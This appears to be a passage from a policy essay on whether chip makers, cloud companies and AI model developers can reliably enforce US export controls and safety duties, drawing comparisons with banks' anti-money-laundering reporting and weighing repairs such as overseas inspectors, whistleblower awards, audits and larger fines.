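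Even a diligent chip seller sees only the company that signs the order. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) treats the misuse of shell companies as a threat to national security, and federal agencies have to apply for access to the government's records of who owns which company. Chip sellers have less information about ownership than those agencies do.

The best reply to the objection that sellers can't identify every buyer is that the law can make them refuse the ones they can't identify. BIS has done this for foundries and, since November 2026, for exports to data centres that won't disclose their owners, though buyers with forged documents still get through.

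The idea behind using companies to stop supply is an old one in law. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented. A product's only maker is in a strong position to prevent misuse, because buyers cannot get the product elsewhere.

The problem is that sellers earn their money from the customers they have to police. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) studies large American firms that regulators order to police other businesses, such as banks that have to check their call centres. Those firms have power because they are usually the customer, and a call centre that loses a bank's business may go under. An auditor has less power because it is paid by the company it checks, which can respond to criticism by hiring another auditor. Chip sellers are closer to the auditor. Scarcity helps them for now,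 since a seller with months of unfilled orders can drop a buyer it has doubts about at little cost, but doing so would cost more in a glut.

Sellers also can't recall what they have delivered, though they keep some influence over regular customers through repairs, spare parts and future orders. If they refuse an order, a rival may fill it, as Seagate did for Huawei.

### What failure costs, and who would notice

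Penalties have grown quickly. Kessler testified that BIS imposed $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, and that its administrative penalties by July 2026 were already double those of the previous year. Shareholders may also sue companies over compliance failures. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) lists securities lawsuits as a new consequence of such failures and cites a class action from March 2026.

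The sums are still small relative to the trade. BIS's penalties for 2025 total less than a third of one per cent of Nvidia's annual revenue from computing chips. Peters (2026), who runs BIS's enforcement arm, told a House subcommittee that the financial penalties are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". Officials who want more powers have a reason to say this, but the Seagate settlement, at 27% of the sales, supports him.

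Complying with the control also costs a company more than the lost profit. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) reports that BIS is taking longer to process licence applications than at any time in more than 30 years. A company that complies by applying for a licence may lose the customer while it waits.

The weakest part of the American system is the government's ability to notice failures. BIS officers visit buyers abroad before a licence decision to check that they are what they claim to be, and again after shipment to check that the goods are there and in proper use. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 visits after shipment in China and Hong Kong from fiscal year 2020 to 2024. American companies sent 9.3 million exports there in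 those years, so officers checked about one in 14,600.

Most of those exports presumably needed no licence, so that ratio makes the checking look thinner than it is. The handling of the 642 cases is more worrying. Staff had left 99 open, some for years, and in 23 of those nobody had made the visit. In 13 cases they had failed to add a Chinese party with an unsatisfactory result to BIS's watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because the case-tracking software can't send reminders. The goods behind the 23 missed visits were worth only $1.75 million, but the agency can't expect companies to fear its checks much when it loses track of 15% of them.

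Smugglers also prepare for visits. *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* (Suri, 2026) mentions a case in which someone peeled off serial-number labels with a hair dryer and stuck them on other machines.

Others do notice diversions, though. An outside laboratory found TSMC's chip in Huawei's processor, and the Commerce Department's monitoring picked up Megaspeed. Large diversions leave traces in too many places to stay hidden forever, but for deterrence, how quickly they are found matters almost as much as whether they are.

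### What the opposing government can add

Beijing's threats against a supplier are weaker when China wants the supplier's goods. Punishing a supplier for refusing one sale may cut Chinese buyers off from everything else it sells. A threat to close the market also loses its force once the market is closed, as it now largely is for Nvidia's data-centre chips. So far, Beijing has put much less pressure on Nvidia than Decree 835 allows.

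However, a company that sells nothing in China may still buy materials, employ people or own a factory there. Nexperia's headquarters lost the use of its Chinese plants within weeks. The US government itself has backed down under this kind of pressure. Timura and Toussaint describe the affiliates rule as a "diplomatic bargaining chip" that Washington suspended after trade talks with Beijing. If the United States did not hold out against this pressure, a private company can hardly be expected to do so alone.

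A company's managers have to decide whether to ship before they know how the bargaining between governments will end. Such threats can still influence them, even if governments make and lift the threats as part of that bargaining and companies usually come out with their business intact.

### The premises along the supply chain

How many premises hold depends on where a company stands in the chain. The verdicts below are judgements from the cases in earlier sections.

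| Company | Sees the user | Can stop the supply | Loses more by failing | Government would notice | Can bear the opposing government's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmakers | Partly: engineers visit the factory, but the owner can split advanced production between linked plants | Mostly: machines need the maker's parts and service | Doubtful: one large account can be worth more than the maximum fine | Slowly: machines are few and large, yet the Applied Materials case took over five years | Doubtful: China still buys a large share of their output |
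| Chip factories | Mostly: they hold the design, though a front may have ordered it | Yes: the chip doesn't exist until they make it | Mostly: an unapproved design counts against the sale whatever they knew | Mostly: a laboratory can open a chip and identify its maker | Partly: Chinese blocking rules fit a ban on a Taiwanese factory's sales unusually well |
| Chip designers | Poorly: two or three sales may separate them from the user | Partly: they can refuse orders but not recall chips | Doubtful: margins are high and the government needs them | Poorly: a chip found in China may have passed through several lawful sales | Partly: Beijing already keeps many of their chips out |
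| Server makers | Partly: they deliver to an address, which may hold dummies | Partly: rivals build similar machines | Mostly: thin margins make a small risk enough, though sales staff may gain personally | Poorly: inspectors who count boxes can miss a swap | Partly: few depend on Chinese buyers, but many need parts from China |
| Cloud companies | Partly: they see use, but not always the parent company behind the account | Yes: they can end access at any time | Mostly, while chips are scarce: other customers will pay nearly as much | Poorly: the chips are exactly where they should be | Partly: a customer they cut off has a contract to sue on |
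| Model developers | Partly: they can read requests, but proxies hide the sender | Yes for an online service, no for published weights | Unclear: US law sets few limits on whom they serve | Poorly: officials mostly learn what developers tell them | Mostly: the leading American ones already refuse Chinese customers |

The argument is strongest for chip factories, partly because BIS rewrote the rules for them after the Sophgo affair. It is weakest for chip designers, although the chip controls depend on them more than on anyone else. Cloud companies and model developers can cut off supply most reliably, but they are also the least likely to be caught if they don't.

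### Banks, which have done this since 1970

American banks have policed their customers for longer than any chip company has. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws, a bank must identify its customers, find out who owns a company that opens an account, and establish what the account is for. It then monitors the account, automatically reporting cash transactions above $10,000 and filing a suspicious-activity report when a payment makes no sense or looks criminal. The bank may not tell the customer about that report, and the law protects the bank from lawsuits for filing it.

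FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the Treasury unit that receives the reports, counts 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in the year. Only 11.7% of the criminal investigations that the IRS, the tax agency, opened that year began with a bank report, but in 88.6% of them banks had filed at least one report about the main suspect. The share of active FBI investigations linked to such reports ranged from 15% for international terrorism to 48% for organised drug crime. Review teams that search the reports for leads seized $385.4 million over three years, according to the IRS.

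Critics think this is a poor return. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that only about 275 IRS investigations began with a suspicious-activity report. On his assumptions, the total for every kind of report is about 308. He compares this with an industry estimate that financial institutions spend $59 billion a year on compliance.

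The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the IRS is only one of the agencies that use the reports and nobody can count the criminals whom the checks kept out, but it is fair about the waste. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) counts roughly 167 million cash reports over ten fiscal years. Police looked up about 5.4% of them in FinCEN's database, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) notes GAO's finding that FinCEN gets little information from police about how they use the reports, so FinCEN, which runs the system, has trouble judging it.

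Bank reports therefore seem more useful for investigating known suspects than for finding new ones. Chip sellers' records would probably work the same way. They could help trace a server found in Shenzhen back to its first buyer, but would seldom reveal the smuggler beforehand.

The checks shut out some small customers, a harm that no budget shows. A bank has the same reason to close a small, doubtful account as the distributor had to refuse the $10,000 order. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which by most accounts handled the majority of the money that Somalis in the United States sent home, closed the accounts of its Somali money-transfer companies. In its 2023 strategy on this problem, which bankers call de-risking, the Treasury named small money-transfer firms, charities working in dangerous places and small foreign banks as the main victims, and found that profitability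 was the main reason. Making chip sellers vouch for every buyer would probably shut out universities and start-ups in poorer countries in the same way.

When a bank's compliance fails badly, a court or settlement can impose a monitor, an outside expert who examines the bank's files for several years and reports to the authorities. HSBC accepted one in 2012, after Mexican drug cartels laundered money through it, and so did TD Bank in 2024. Outsiders can rarely tell whether monitors work. In 2017, for example, an appeals court ruled that the public had no right to read a report by HSBC's monitor. Eckstein and Shapira argue in *Compliance Gatekeepers* that the outside experts companies hire to vouch for them rarely face consequences when compliance fails.

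Schneier on Security's *It's Time for the Semiconductor Industry to Step Up* argues that chip companies should copy the banks, some of which employ thousands of compliance staff. To show why banks take this duty seriously, it cites TD Bank, which paid almost $2 billion in penalties. The example also weakens the argument, because TD Bank failed to comply even after decades under these rules.

A better reason why banks mostly comply is that officials examine them regularly. According to regreport.info's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020), examiners cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations each year from 2015 to 2018, and only a small percentage of those violations pointed to weaknesses in a bank's whole programme. BIS has nothing comparable. The agency's inspector general found that BIS had no programme for testing whether companies' internal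 controls work, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS can better minimize risk of unauthorized releases to China, report says*.

The banks' record is weak evidence of how companies respond to pressure from an opposing government, because drug cartels can't summon a bank's executives or freeze its assets. When two governments made conflicting demands over Iran, European companies obeyed the one that posed the bigger threat.

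### Repairs that make failure easier to see

The most obvious fix is to station more inspectors abroad, and the number has already risen. In June 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 12 export control officers overseas and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). By July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials overseas, and Kessler was asking for money to station 65. An older BIS page, *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*, lists one officer in Singapore, who also covers Malaysia and Australia.

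Eleven officers carried out over 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, according to an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026). At that rate, about 127 checks per officer, 65 officers could carry out over 8,000 a year, enough to cover most large data centres in Southeast Asia but only a small fraction of total trade.

Inspectors also need the host country to let them in. In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy against delays in scheduling its checks. Kurland (2024), then a BIS enforcement official, reports that in 2023 the agency put 31 parties in China on its Unverified List, which subjects buyers to extra restrictions, for failing to schedule checks in time. Checks after shipment in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 the next year, according to the inspector general. China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions in the winter of 2022–23,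 so the policy doesn't explain the whole increase. The increase still suggests that threatening Chinese buyers with restrictions can get inspectors access they couldn't get by asking.

Company insiders see violations that inspectors miss. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to pay insiders who report them, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would give a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the fine that the government collects, and would let employees who suffer retaliation sue for their jobs and double their lost pay. In Alder's case, the sales director stood to make $200,000 from the forbidden order. A colleague who reported it could receive between $4 million and $12 million if BIS collected the full $40 million.

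This is probably the cheapest fix available, and it targets the right cases, such as Cadence, where several employees knew who the customer was. But the bill has gaps. People who learned of a breach through compliance or audit work generally can't claim an award until 120 days after reporting it internally. Awards also depend on a fine that someone can pay, so a tip about a shell company with no assets earns nothing. Foreigners can claim awards, but an American court can do little to protect an employee in Shanghai whom the Chinese police want to question.

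A familiar problem with independent audits is that the company pays the auditor. Van Loo points out that when the Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to hire an outside auditor, the auditor's main sanction was refusing to sign off, and Facebook could respond by hiring another. Eckstein and Shapira propose that authorities stop treating companies leniently for relying on outside experts unless those experts face real liability or at least have to work transparently. BIS could go further by choosing the auditor itself and billing the company.

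Banks have a legal protection for sharing suspicions with one another, which chip companies lack. More than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to use it, according to FinCEN. Few use it much, as only about 1.4% of suspicious-activity reports mention such an exchange. But a similar scheme for chips would have let Nvidia warn server makers about Megaspeed in June 2025, instead of leaving them to wait 17 months for the Entity List.

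### Repairs that change what a company stands to lose

Peters wants larger fines and compares the export law unfavourably with the arms-export law, which allows about $1.2 million per unlawful transaction. That limit is higher only for sales below about $600,000, because the export law already allows fines of twice a sale's value. To increase fines on larger sales, Congress would have to raise that multiple. If the maximum were four times the value instead of two, Alder would obey once the chance of punishment reached 15%, instead of 30%.

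A higher chance of punishment would deter violations as well as larger fines would, with less harm. Larger fines also fall on companies that honestly misjudge a buyer, and the study of American suppliers showed how readily they drop lawful customers when a listing frightens them. More inspectors and paid informants raise the chance of catching the guilty without raising the penalty for an honest mistake. In a case like that of Applied Materials, though, a fine based on the value of the whole customer account would deter better than one based on the invoices.

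Shared liability spreads enforcement work to whoever is closest to the user. BIS has started to apply it, penalising Exyte, a European company, $1.5 million after its subsidiary in China transferred chipmaking items to a factory on the Entity List. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* now gives cloud providers, data-centre operators and banks separate advice about their exposure. Liability works badly against a distributor with no assets, but lenders can put pressure on a data centre that is beyond BIS's reach. The compliance clause in the Bridge Data Centres loan may do more to secure compliance than the rule it refers to.

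Allied governments could remove a company's fear that a rival will take the orders it refuses. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* finds that American allies often lack equivalents of the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule, but can generally impose some controls on advanced chips and equipment. Missing laws therefore explain only part of the gap between American and allied controls, and the rest depends on whether allies are willing and have the staff. Drezner finds that coalitions decay once they form, which is a reason to keep expectations low. Even so, a chip-equipment maker in California has less reason to cheat if its Dutch and Japanese competitors must refuse the same orders.

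Protecting companies against retaliation is the repair with the least evidence behind it. A government could compensate a company for what the opposing government takes. If Country A covered half of Alder's expected $4 million in retaliation, the chance of punishment at which compliance becomes worthwhile would fall from 40% to 35%. The sums become impossible at real scale, since Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Chinese sales in one quarter was about 20 times BIS's annual enforcement budget. Beijing would also know that the American treasury would bear every penalty it imposed, which might encourage it to impose more.

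A government can also protect companies less expensively through a political promise not to trade the rule away the following month, so that those that paid to comply don't lose out to less scrupulous rivals. Washington has done the reverse with the H20 and the affiliates rule.

### Safety duties on model developers

Governments also want model developers to report dangerous incidents and to stop people from using their models for certain purposes, such as planning a biological attack. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, generally within 15 days, and protected employees who raise concerns. The argument for relying on companies to do this has the same form, and some of the same repairs apply.

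Rewards and protection for whistleblowers carry over best to AI models, because the relevant facts are inside the company and inspecting goods would not reveal them. Audits also carry over, with the same warning about who pays for them. Penalties need a different base, because a fine of twice the transaction's value is trivial when a dangerous request comes from a customer who pays $20 a month. Inspectors stationed abroad and liability down a chain of distributors matter little for a model that one company runs on its own service.

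Incident reporting differs from bank reporting because developers report on themselves, while banks report on their customers. This is closer to Cadence admitting to its sales, so Early's argument about self-reporting applies. Unless developers expect the authorities to find out anyway, they will mostly report incidents that have already leaked.

The analogy also breaks down for limits on dangerous uses. A company can apply an export control by checking who the customer is, using a list or an ownership test. To enforce a limit on use, it has to detect what customers are doing, and any of them might be doing something prohibited. Suppose 10 million people use a service on a given day and ten of them want help with a weapon. A filter that catches all ten but wrongly flags one in a thousand honest users will also flag about 10,000 honest people. A developer that had to report every flag would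 soon be sending the government something like the banks' millions of unread reports, and one that banned every flagged user would cut off thousands of lawful customers.

The last premise changes most. Safety duties usually aren't aimed at a rival country, so no opposing government has much reason to punish a developer for carrying them out. The pressure comes instead from competitors, because a developer that refuses a use may lose the customer to one that allows it or to a model whose weights anyone can download. It can also come from the developer's own government, as Anthropic found with the Pentagon.

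Van Loo warns that conscripting companies as enforcers, if done badly, creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". Chip controls limit that danger somewhat because the government decides which buyers are forbidden. AI developers usually decide for themselves which questions are too dangerous to answer, and the users they refuse have nowhere to appeal.
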